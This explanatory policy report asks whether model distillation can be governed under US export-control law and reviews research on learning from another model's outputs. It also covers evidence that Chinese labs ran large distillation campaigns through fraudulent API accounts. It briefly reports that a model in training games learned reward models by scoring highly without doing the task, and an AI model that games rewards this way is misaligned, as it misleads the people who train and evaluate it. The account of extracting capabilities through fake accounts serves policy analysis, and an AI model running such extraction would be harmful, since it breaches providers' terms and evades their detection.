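# Can model distillation be governed as a form of technology transfer?

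## What are model distillation and technology transfer?

Model distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Technology transfer is the spread of know-how to people who lack it, whether by sale, teaching, hiring or theft. Governments have long required licences for some kinds of technology transfer. Distillation became a concern for trade officials because a developer in another country can do it as a customer, without holding a copy of the teacher. In February 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence that Chinese companies were doing this on an industrial scale, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

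### Teacher and student

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, that turn a prompt into an answer one word-piece at a time. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights on their own servers and sell use of the model through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers without seeing the weights.

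Much distillation is ordinary engineering inside one company. *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, a 2025 explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that developers move selected abilities into a smaller model when a large one costs too much to run, needs hardware the user lacks, or responds too slowly. A firm that wants software to sort insurance claims might have a large model label a hundred thousand of them, then train a small model on the labeled claims. The small model can do little else, but it sorts claims for a fraction of the price.

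How much a student model can learn from its teacher depends on the access its developer has. In white-box distillation, the developer has the teacher's weights and can train the student to match the teacher's internal workings. In black-box distillation, the developer has only prompts and the teacher's answers. Some interfaces fall in between, returning probabilities as well as text. Before a model produces each word-piece, it computes a probability for every candidate. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might assign 90% to Canberra, 7% to Sydney and almost nothing to Vienna. A customer who receives only text sees "Canberra", while one who also receives the probabilities can use them to teach a student that Sydney is a more plausible answer than Vienna.

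In black-box distillation, a developer writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, sends them to the teacher model through its API, stores the answers, discards the bad ones, and continues training its own model on the rest. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, are especially valuable because they show how the model reached that answer. But IAPS records doubts about how serious the threat is, because a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with the student's earlier training and bring no improvement, and distillation may do little for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success.

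A laboratory that shrinks its own model and a rival that copies it from outside could run the same training code. According to IAPS, the difference is the intent to extract capabilities in breach of the provider's terms of service, without paying for the research, computing power and safety work behind those capabilities. This makes regulation awkward, because a ban on the technique would harm the laboratories it was meant to protect. A workable rule has to depend instead on who the parties are, what they agreed, or what passed between them.

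### Why states license know-how

The main American statute on civilian exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that the Act authorises the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), to control dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military, terrorist or law-enforcement ones. BIS does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Congress directed officials to use controls only after weighing the effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary either to restrict exports of items that would add significantly to another country's military potential or to serve foreign policy.

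Controls on goods alone would be badly inadequate, because a country that obtains the underlying technology may be able to make the goods itself. Suppose a laboratory in Ohio designs turbine blades for jet engines. A foreign air force that obtains the drawings, rather than a single finished blade, can make as many blades as it likes if it has a competent factory, and none of them will pass through American customs. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, calls this level of know-how "build-to-print" technology. It is enough for a capable manufacturer to make the part from drawings, but it doesn't include the design methods and engineering analysis behind the part. A manufacturer that also obtains the design methods can develop the next blade, which is worse from the licensing state's point of view.

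BIS also tries to control know-how after it has left the country. Foreign technology that draws on controlled American technology normally falls outside the EAR if the American share is no more than 10% or 25% of its value, depending on the destination. But under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the regulations, some turbine technology stays controlled in any amount when people abroad redraw it, consult it or mix it with their own. American export law therefore already controls some jet engine knowledge after it changes form.

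### The Ohio drawings under US law

Suppose the laboratory hires an engineer, a Chinese citizen with a temporary work visa, and a colleague shows the engineer the blade drawings. Whether the colleague has exported something depends on several linked definitions.

The EAR apply to items, meaning commodities, software and technology. The blade is a commodity, and the drawings are technology, meaning information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. Technology can take any form, from blueprints and computer files to conversation. It is always defined in relation to an item, so the laboratory cannot classify the drawings without saying what they help someone make.

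The exporter then looks for them on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number. For example, 9E003 covers certain turbine engine technology, with the 9 standing for propulsion and the E for technology. The entry and the destination country usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence. The list is partly shaped by diplomacy. For example, BIS (2023) amended it to carry out decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that maintains common control lists.

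Showing the drawings to the engineer is a release if the engineer can read them. BIS counts as a release any inspection that reveals controlled technology to a foreign person, and any spoken or written exchange of it. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, gives reading specifications and plans as an example. Seeing a finished blade through a window would not ordinarily reveal controlled technology.

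An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and is called a deemed export. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If that country is China, a laboratory in Ohio that shows the person technical drawings needs whatever licence it would need to send the drawings to China.

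Small changes in the facts would change the result. The rule does not apply if the engineer is a US permanent resident, according to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*. Nor does it apply to information in a published patent, or to research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Deemed exports cover source code but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs and people can hardly read. Letting the engineer run the laboratory's simulation program is therefore not a deemed export of the program, but showing the engineer its source code may be. Sending a file abroad is not an export if the sender protects it with end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries, including China. For both code and encrypted files, much depends on whether a foreign person can read the know-how.

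BIS can also act without rewriting the list. It can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that specific items it exports now need a licence, even if they didn't before. Chip companies received such letters in 2022, shortly before that October's rules on exports to China. A lawyer complained to Export Compliance Daily (2023) that the letters restrict some firms and not their competitors. The Entity List, which BIS first published in 1997, names foreign parties that officials reasonably believe are involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. BIS requires a licence for sending these parties the items specified in their entry. Each entry also states the policy for reviewing licence applications, which can be a presumption of denial.

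### Sixteen million exchanges

Everything in the Ohio case depends on there being a sender and an identifiable thing to send. The laboratory knows which drawings it will show and to whom. A company applying to export technology describes it in enough detail for BIS's technical staff to judge the effect on national security. The recipient signs a letter of assurance promising not to release the data, or the direct product of the data, to nationals of specified countries.

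In a second case, the laboratory keeps the drawings in its safe and sells time on its test bench. Customers submit a fuel flow, an air temperature and a shaft speed, and receive a thrust and a blade temperature. Any single reading might interest an airline mechanic but would not cause alarm. One customer, using several thousand names, buys readings for every combination of settings and adjusts its own blade design until it reproduces them. The customer has built the capability itself without seeing a drawing, and the laboratory cannot identify a single reading that revealed the design.

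An AI provider facing a distiller is in roughly that position. IAPS reports that Anthropic identified more than 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, an unremarkable number for a programmer who uses a model every day. The campaigns targeted coding, the use of software tools and multi-step tasks, which honest customers also pay for.

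The test bench is an imperfect comparison. A turbine maker with a table of readings still has to find an alloy and a shape that would produce them, which could take years, whereas a distiller's training software does the equivalent search automatically by adjusting the student's weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. Answers are therefore much closer to usable raw material than thrust readings are. But the distiller doesn't get the teacher's weights, its training data or the methods its developer used. In the EAR's terms, it has neither the drawing nor the design method, yet it may still end up with a product that does much of the same work. People who want to control distillation will point to that product, while those who doubt that export law can reach it will ask which information the provider released.

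### Four things a rule could target

A rule on distillation could cover the original model's weights, its answers, access to it, or what the distiller does. Each choice would bind different people and leave different things uncovered. Much of the confusion about governing distillation comes from treating "the model" as a single thing to control.

Weights are the closest equivalent to the drawings, because they are stored in a file in a known place that someone either hands over or does not. The Commerce Control List classifies them as computer technology under entry 4E091, which dates from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS has a policy of not enforcing the rule, but warns exporters not to read too much into that policy. On paper, the control extends to weights trained abroad on certain advanced computing equipment that is itself subject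 to the EAR, so it could cover a student model because of the hardware used to train it, regardless of any distillation. Controlling the teacher's weights, however, prevents only theft and white-box distillation, since black-box distillation doesn't require access to them.

In distillation, a model's answers are what cross the border. A rule about answers would limit what kinds of text a provider may send and to whom. Such a rule is at least conceivable for a single dangerous answer, such as detailed instructions for making a controlled turbine blade. It is much harder to write one for answers that matter only in bulk, because nothing in the ten-thousandth reply about a spreadsheet formula marks it as needing a licence.

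Access means having an account, an API key and permission to send prompts. A government can license access or cut it off. In June 2026, the United States issued a directive that barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, then lifted it after 18 days, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The EAR provide a partial precedent, since BIS classifies a software licence key with the software it unlocks. An API key differs because it opens a service, and the customer never receives the software. Controlling access spares officials from having to decide which answers are harmful, but it shuts out everyone in the excluded group, including people who only wanted help with their work.

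The remaining option is to regulate the distiller's own conduct, which includes opening accounts under false names, collecting answers in breach of the provider's terms, and training a competing model on them. The law can address this conduct without finding that an export occurred. A provider would probably pursue claims of fraud and breach of contract before worrying about the loss of its designs. IAPS leans toward this approach, proposing that officials consider adding the companies responsible to the Entity List and explore sanctions under a 2022 statute on trade secret theft. Rules on weights, answers and access bind American providers, which BIS can inspect and fine. A rule on conduct would target companies in Hangzhou or Beijing, and an Entity List entry could only restrict their access to other things they want from abroad, such as chips, after they had already obtained the answers.

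## What can a model learn from another model's answers alone?

A company that distills a rival's model through an API usually gets only text, so the case for controlling distillation depends on how much ability a model can gain from text. Experiments since 2023 suggest that it can gain a lot, especially when the answers include reasoning and focus on one kind of task. They also suggest that the model must already be capable before it is trained on the answers.

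### Choosing, collecting and discarding

Fine-tuning is the last step of black-box distillation, when a developer continues training its model on the answers it has kept. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) documented every step in *s1* and released their data. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics problems, with some from science olympiads and law school admission tests. They sent each question to a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, through its API, and stored the reasoning trace and the answer. They then dropped failed requests and badly formatted text, which left 51,581 questions. Two existing models, including the one they would later train, attempted each question, and the researchers removed any that either model could solve, since those were probably too easy to teach the trained model much. From the remaining 24,496 they drew 1,000 across 50 subject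 areas, favouring questions with long reasoning traces.

The researchers accepted incorrect answers because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning, and a grading model marked only 53.6% of the final thousand as correct. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was stricter with the training data for its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes sampling several answers to each reasoning prompt from an earlier version of the model and keeping only the correct ones.

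### What the text leaves out

Distillation originally used more than text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large one assigned to every possible answer. A network first computes a raw score z for each candidate, then converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

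T is called the temperature. It is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the probabilities. For the teacher that gave Canberra 90% and Sydney 7%, raising T from 1 to 2 shrinks the ratio between them from about 13 to 1 to less than 4 to 1, so the second choice counts for more in training. The student then minimises this loss:

loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here p stands for the teacher's softened probabilities and q for the student's. The loss is smallest when the two match.

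The probabilities a teacher model assigns to wrong answers show how it generalises. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far higher chance than of being a carrot. When Hinton and his coauthors tested this on handwritten digits, a small student network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also learned to match a larger teacher's probabilities. The teacher made 67. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had learned about them only from the probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to pictures of other digits.

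A customer who receives only text cannot compute that loss. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, offered a substitute for machine translation, which was to train the student on the teacher's finished sentence as if it were the correct one. For a language model, the loss becomes the student's average negative log-likelihood of the teacher's tokens, or word-pieces:

loss = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

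The teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, and p is the probability the student gives each one, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. If the student gives "Canberra" a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the sum, and at 90% it adds 0.11. Training therefore changes the student most at tokens it gave a low probability and hardly at all at tokens it already gave a high one. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows this by working out the gradient.

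The text-only loss ignores the alternatives. Two students that each give Canberra 50% get the same score, even if one puts the other half on Sydney and the other puts it on Vienna. The text also doesn't show whether the teacher gave Canberra 90% or 51%. In principle, the loss should sum over every answer the teacher might have written, weighted by its probability. *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) describes the usual shortcut, which keeps only one answer from that sum. A developer can recover some of the missing information by asking the same question repeatedly. If the teacher gives Canberra 90%, about ninety of a hundred samples should be "Canberra". This works badly for long answers, because hardly any two will be alike.

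Reasoning traces make up for some of the loss. A short answer such as "Canberra" gives the student a token or two to learn from, while a worked solution of 5,000 tokens gives it 5,000 predictions to learn from, some of which concern which step to try next.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early attempts to copy a leading model had discouraging results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. They collected ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted online, so this part of the work required no API queries. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did little or no better than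 their base models, and sometimes did worse.

The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model produced a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most training data did so 81% of the time. Narrow training worked better for improving performance on a specific task. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before any imitation training, 15 after training on the broad mix of conversations, and 27 after training on about 6,000 examples that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the test. The last score was close to ChatGPT's 31. Gudibande and his colleagues concluded that copying a specific behaviour was feasible, but that matching ChatGPT across the board would take an enormous dataset or a better base model.

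The s1 experiment made small datasets look much more effective. Its student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and training on 1,000 selected examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems, the student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. It reached 56.7% when the researchers' software kept it from ending its reasoning early and added the word "Wait". The teacher scored 60.0%. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave a score of only 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%. That is just one problem more than with the selected thousand, so the full set isn't clearly better.

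Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student had already learned to reason in pretraining, the initial training on trillions of tokens of text, and that fine-tuning only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same model, presents this as a finding of the experiment. If this is right, the teacher's answers may have given the student a habit of extended reasoning more than any new mathematics.

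In a follow-up that complicates that explanation, the s1 team kept the same thousand questions but replaced Gemini's traces with ones from DeepSeek's R1. On the 2025 AIME, the score without the "Wait" technique rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Either R1's traces contained something that Gemini's didn't, or some traces are much better than others at drawing out what a model can already do. In both cases, a regulator would have reason to care which model was the teacher.

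DeepSeek ran the experiment on a larger scale with its own model as the teacher. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the research behind R1, the company distilled 800,000 samples into Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by large-scale reinforcement learning instead. The s1 team's later comparison lists only 58.3% for the same student, which is still higher than 47.0% but leaves the size of the advantage uncertain. For a small model, at least, imitating a strong teacher seems to work better than reinforcement learning without one.

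### Copying an agent's work

Researchers have recently distilled agents too, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Each training example is then a trajectory, the record of one attempt at a task. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a trajectory contains a model's reasoning and tool calls as it tries to repair real software, along with a reward signal for the result. Most successful attempts took 20 to 60 turns.

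American proprietary models can serve as teachers, but so can Chinese models. *SWE-Next* (2026) used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini to produce 3,700 selected trajectories for students with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) contains more than 200,000 trajectories in nine programming languages. Its teachers, Minimax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, both come from Chinese companies, so a control on American models would not have prevented that transfer. Its agents resolved 61.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, and 36.8% in the harder SWE-bench Pro.

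Selection matters for agents too. The standard filter keeps any trajectory whose final code passes the tests, even if the agent took needless steps or succeeded by luck. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) used the known correct fix to curate the intermediate steps, without showing the fix to the student model. With only 1,800 trajectories, this method improved success rates by up to 10.8 points over the standard filter.

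### The teacher as examiner

A teacher model can also supply tasks or scores for a student's reinforcement learning, even if the student never imitates the teacher's text. A program can check a mathematical answer or run code, but advice has no answer key, so developers often use a model to score it.

DeepSeek used one of its own models, V3, to compare pairs of answers to the same query. It ran each comparison four times with the order randomised and kept the pair only if the preference was clear. The resulting 66,000 pairs trained a reward model, which then scored R1's answers for helpfulness during reinforcement learning. A developer could buy the same kind of judgments from a rival's API, and the replies would look like ordinary feedback on a draft.

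Using another model as a judge probably helps more with tone and general usefulness than with hard reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for mathematics, coding and logic because a model in training tends to find ways to score highly without doing the task well. In the last stage of R1's training, it used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. This limit partly supports the doubt IAPS recorded about how much distillation can do for reinforcement learning.

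A teacher model can also write the tasks. The 6,000 examples that improved the 2023 student on factual questions came from ten seed questions. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming contest problems whose test cases were not public, and had an older model write programs to generate new test cases. DeepSeek then checked these tests against solutions already known to be right or wrong.

The s1 researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the two models' attempts and to sort the questions by subject. Claude's answers helped determine the student's thousand training examples, but the student trained on Gemini's text. A rule that defined distillation as training on a model's outputs would probably not cover Claude's role.

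### What the student must supply

A stronger student model benefits more from the same answers. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on the same 17,000 reasoning traces. On the 2024 AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 15.0%, the 7-billion 32.7%, the 14-billion 43.8% and the 32-billion 54.2%. More data can partly compensate for a smaller model. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 46.7% when trained on a different set of 114,000 traces.

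Distillation can also fail. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced 24 students by combining four base models of up to 4 billion parameters with three teachers and two sets of prompts. Only 19 improved on their base model.

Someone therefore has to pay for pretraining, but it need not be the distiller. The s1 team started from a model that anyone can download, as did most of the other researchers discussed here. A company that wants to compete at the frontier probably needs a stronger base model and the computing power to train it.

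A student model also needs reinforcement learning of its own to overtake its teacher, because imitation alone roughly limits it to the teacher's level, as Gudibande and colleagues point out. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1, shows how far a model can go without a teacher's worked answers. Starting from a strong base model and using only automatic checks of its answers and their format, it rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. It generated 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total. A laboratory that can train a model this way can use a rival's outputs to save time, while a weaker laboratory may depend on them but will get less out of them.

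### Thirteen million exchanges in tokens

The largest single campaign in Anthropic's February 2026 account involved about 13 million exchanges. If those exchanges averaged 5,355 tokens, as the examples in R1's fine-tuning set did, the campaign collected about 70 billion tokens (13 million × 5,355).

| Body of text | Tokens | Compared with 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| s1's 1,000 examples | 4.7 million | about 1/15,000 |
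| Largest imitation set in the 2023 study | 150 million | about 1/460 |
| R1's fine-tuning set (804,745 examples) | 4.3 billion | about 1/16 |
| Pretraining corpus of DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 was built | 14.8 trillion | about 210 times |

The assumption may well be too generous. The general, non-reasoning examples in R1's set averaged about 1,420 tokens, and at that length the campaign would have yielded 18 billion tokens, about four times the whole R1 set. Discarding wrong or repetitive answers would reduce that total further. Some providers also show a summary instead of the full reasoning trace, though Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that student models can learn something even from summaries.

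For agent work, trajectories are a better unit than tokens. If each exchange was one turn and a task took 40 turns, 13 million exchanges would make 325,000 trajectories, more than the roughly 200,000 in Open-SWE-Traces.

Under any of these assumptions, the campaign could have supplied more than enough text for fine-tuning. But even the high estimate is less than 0.5% of the pretraining corpus. A campaign of this size could considerably improve a model that is already capable, but it could not replace the work of building one.

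### Why a rule cannot look at one answer

These datasets are valuable because they contain many answers, selected for usefulness and concentrated on a particular skill. No single exchange in them contains the capability the student acquires.

A rule could count exchanges instead, but volume alone is a poor guide. The s1 student learned from 1,000 examples, and one busy programmer might have more exchanges than that with a model in a few weeks. The researchers queried Gemini 59,000 times to produce those examples, but they could have done much of the filtering beforehand, because finding questions that the student can't solve doesn't require the teacher. An insurer that has a model label a hundred thousand claims would exceed any limit low enough to catch a careful distiller.

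The focus of the questions might be more revealing. In the 2023 experiment, training on about 6,000 narrow examples improved the model more than training on a much larger and more varied collection, so a long run of similar, difficult questions is a reasonable warning sign of distillation. However, a software company using a model to fix its own code would produce the same pattern.

The filtered dataset is the nearest equivalent to a set of engineering drawings. An official could describe the file, and it contains most of what the student will learn from the teacher. But the distiller assembles it on its own computers, after the provider has sent the answers.

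## How much has distillation contributed to Chinese models?

Chinese developers have trained models on the answers of American models, some on a very large scale. It is far less clear how much of their progress this explains. Most of the public evidence comes from American companies that compete with them, and the government agencies that added to it did not publish their data. On balance, the evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese companies time and computing power. It does not establish the stronger claim, which three American agencies made in September 2026, that distillation is the core of these companies' work.

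### The counts

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and does not offer them commercially in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Anthropic linked the accounts used for these exchanges to the three companies mainly through technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic then released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

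In June, Anthropic told two US senators about another campaign, which it attributed to operators linked to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) later gave a much larger set of figures.

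| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none reported | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
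| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new count | |

The June and September counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The September figures alone come to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times February's total, though some of the growth may be due to better detection.

These are counts of exchanges, many of which never became training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba's campaign is closer to the usual idea of distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning and used it to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

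Google and OpenAI have disclosed less than Anthropic. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reasoning traces but did not explicitly name anyone, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' reasoning around the release of R1 in early 2025. In September 2026, it said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to do the same, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). Only Anthropic has published counts for each company, so most of the public evidence concerns traffic to Claude.

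### Accusations from Washington

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. He did not explain how the government knew (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer places in a model's outputs to recognise later use of them.

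In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The agencies listed the American models that several of the companies had used and the skills they had sought, but published no supporting data.

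### Evidence from Chinese papers

Reuters looked for evidence that did not depend on the accusers, reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and making 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for the company's smaller Qwen models.

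An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers were training systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on similar literature and concludes that distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models.

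The papers leave little doubt that distillation is common, because they describe the researchers' own use of it. They are weaker evidence about the leading models. A project with 10,750 examples shows what one university group tried, but the training data for Kimi K3 or the latest Qwen could be quite different. Outside researchers who tested Kimi and GLM models saw behaviour consistent with distillation, but one of them told The Stack, for *Stolen valor*, that "there's no proof".

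### From large scale to large effect

The three agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was central. CNAS makes the same inference more carefully. It argues that these companies are technically skilled and face fierce competition, so the serious effort they have put into distillation and avoiding detection would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't helping them.

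This is a good reason to think that distillation is worth more to the companies than it costs them. But it costs little compared with the alternatives, so it could be worth the effort even if it accounts for only a modest part of their success. Anthropic and the agencies themselves stress how much money distillation saves.

CNAS adds three pieces of evidence. First, Chinese researchers have spoken of their industry's reliance on distillation, including one at Fudan University who said that companies must stop depending on "shortcuts". Second, tests by the research group Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved models on specific benchmarks. Third, American laboratories buy expert-written data and practice tasks from companies such as Scale AI. China's industry for supplying this material is less developed, so Chinese developers may get it from American models instead.

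*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. American laboratories pay experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which amounts to distilling people. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, but its developers, like Zyphra, prefer to query models because that is much cheaper and easier. If this is right, losing access to American models would raise Chinese developers' costs, but they could replace what they lost.

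CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can measure the effect directly. A clean test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, but analysts have neither the model nor the data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles, which could mean that coding and science are easier to distil or that Chinese companies put their limited resources into skills that sell.

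### How much is the companies' own engineering?

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, responded to Anthropic's February figures. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. His institute had fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. He therefore judged that the two companies had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully. He called the likely effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Overall, he did not consider distillation a crucial factor in what these companies' models could do.

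The September figures make part of that assessment out of date. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. At Lambert's lower rate, those two weeks would have produced about 120 billion tokens, far more than an experiment by a small team would.

His other argument, which doesn't depend on the counts, concerns how developers now train their best models. In reinforcement learning, a model has to practise on its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. Another model's answers can't replace them. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation helps most earlier, in the fine-tuning that gives a model its first reasoning habits. It is especially useful when a company enters a field where American models are well ahead, such as advanced physics problems. A long process of filtering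 and reinforcement learning follows, and the more that process adds to the final performance, the smaller the share due to distillation. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so even a developer with full access to the best American model might get better results by distilling a smaller one.

Ryan Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions against companies that gain access by fraud, takes a similar view in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). Citing *The distillation panic*, Lambert's May essay on Interconnects, he says that distillation helps Chinese laboratories start reasoning behaviour. He adds that R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its own methods for running many agents together. He expects that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

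In testimony cited in Lambert's essay, a lawyer for OpenAI asked Elon Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another, and then said that xAI had "partly" done so. If American companies also do this, it is harder to argue that distillation sets Chinese developers apart.

The weakest part of the sceptics' case is the assumption that Chinese companies build the rest of their training process themselves. The Zyphra researcher says that the hard parts of reinforcement learning are creating varied practice environments and scoring the results reliably. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop such environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests and to judge outputs. Much of this falls outside the usual definition of distillation, as does the s1 team's use of Claude as a grader, but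 it is still help from an American model at the stage that Lambert and Fedasiuk credit to Chinese engineering.

Dependence on distillation probably also varies between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories such as Moonshot distill because they lack good data, while those inside large technology groups can use data from the group's other businesses. The essay observed that Anthropic had not caught any of the large groups distilling. Anthropic has since attributed the biggest campaign it has identified to Alibaba, one of those groups. But Alibaba may have made more queries because it could afford more, so the campaign's size doesn't show that Alibaba needed distillation more than Moonshot did.

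### Which R1?

The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a problem with dates. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But at least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek had first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

DeepSeek did go on to release new versions under both names, and these explain much of the list.

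| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed teachers that had appeared since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1, first versions | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

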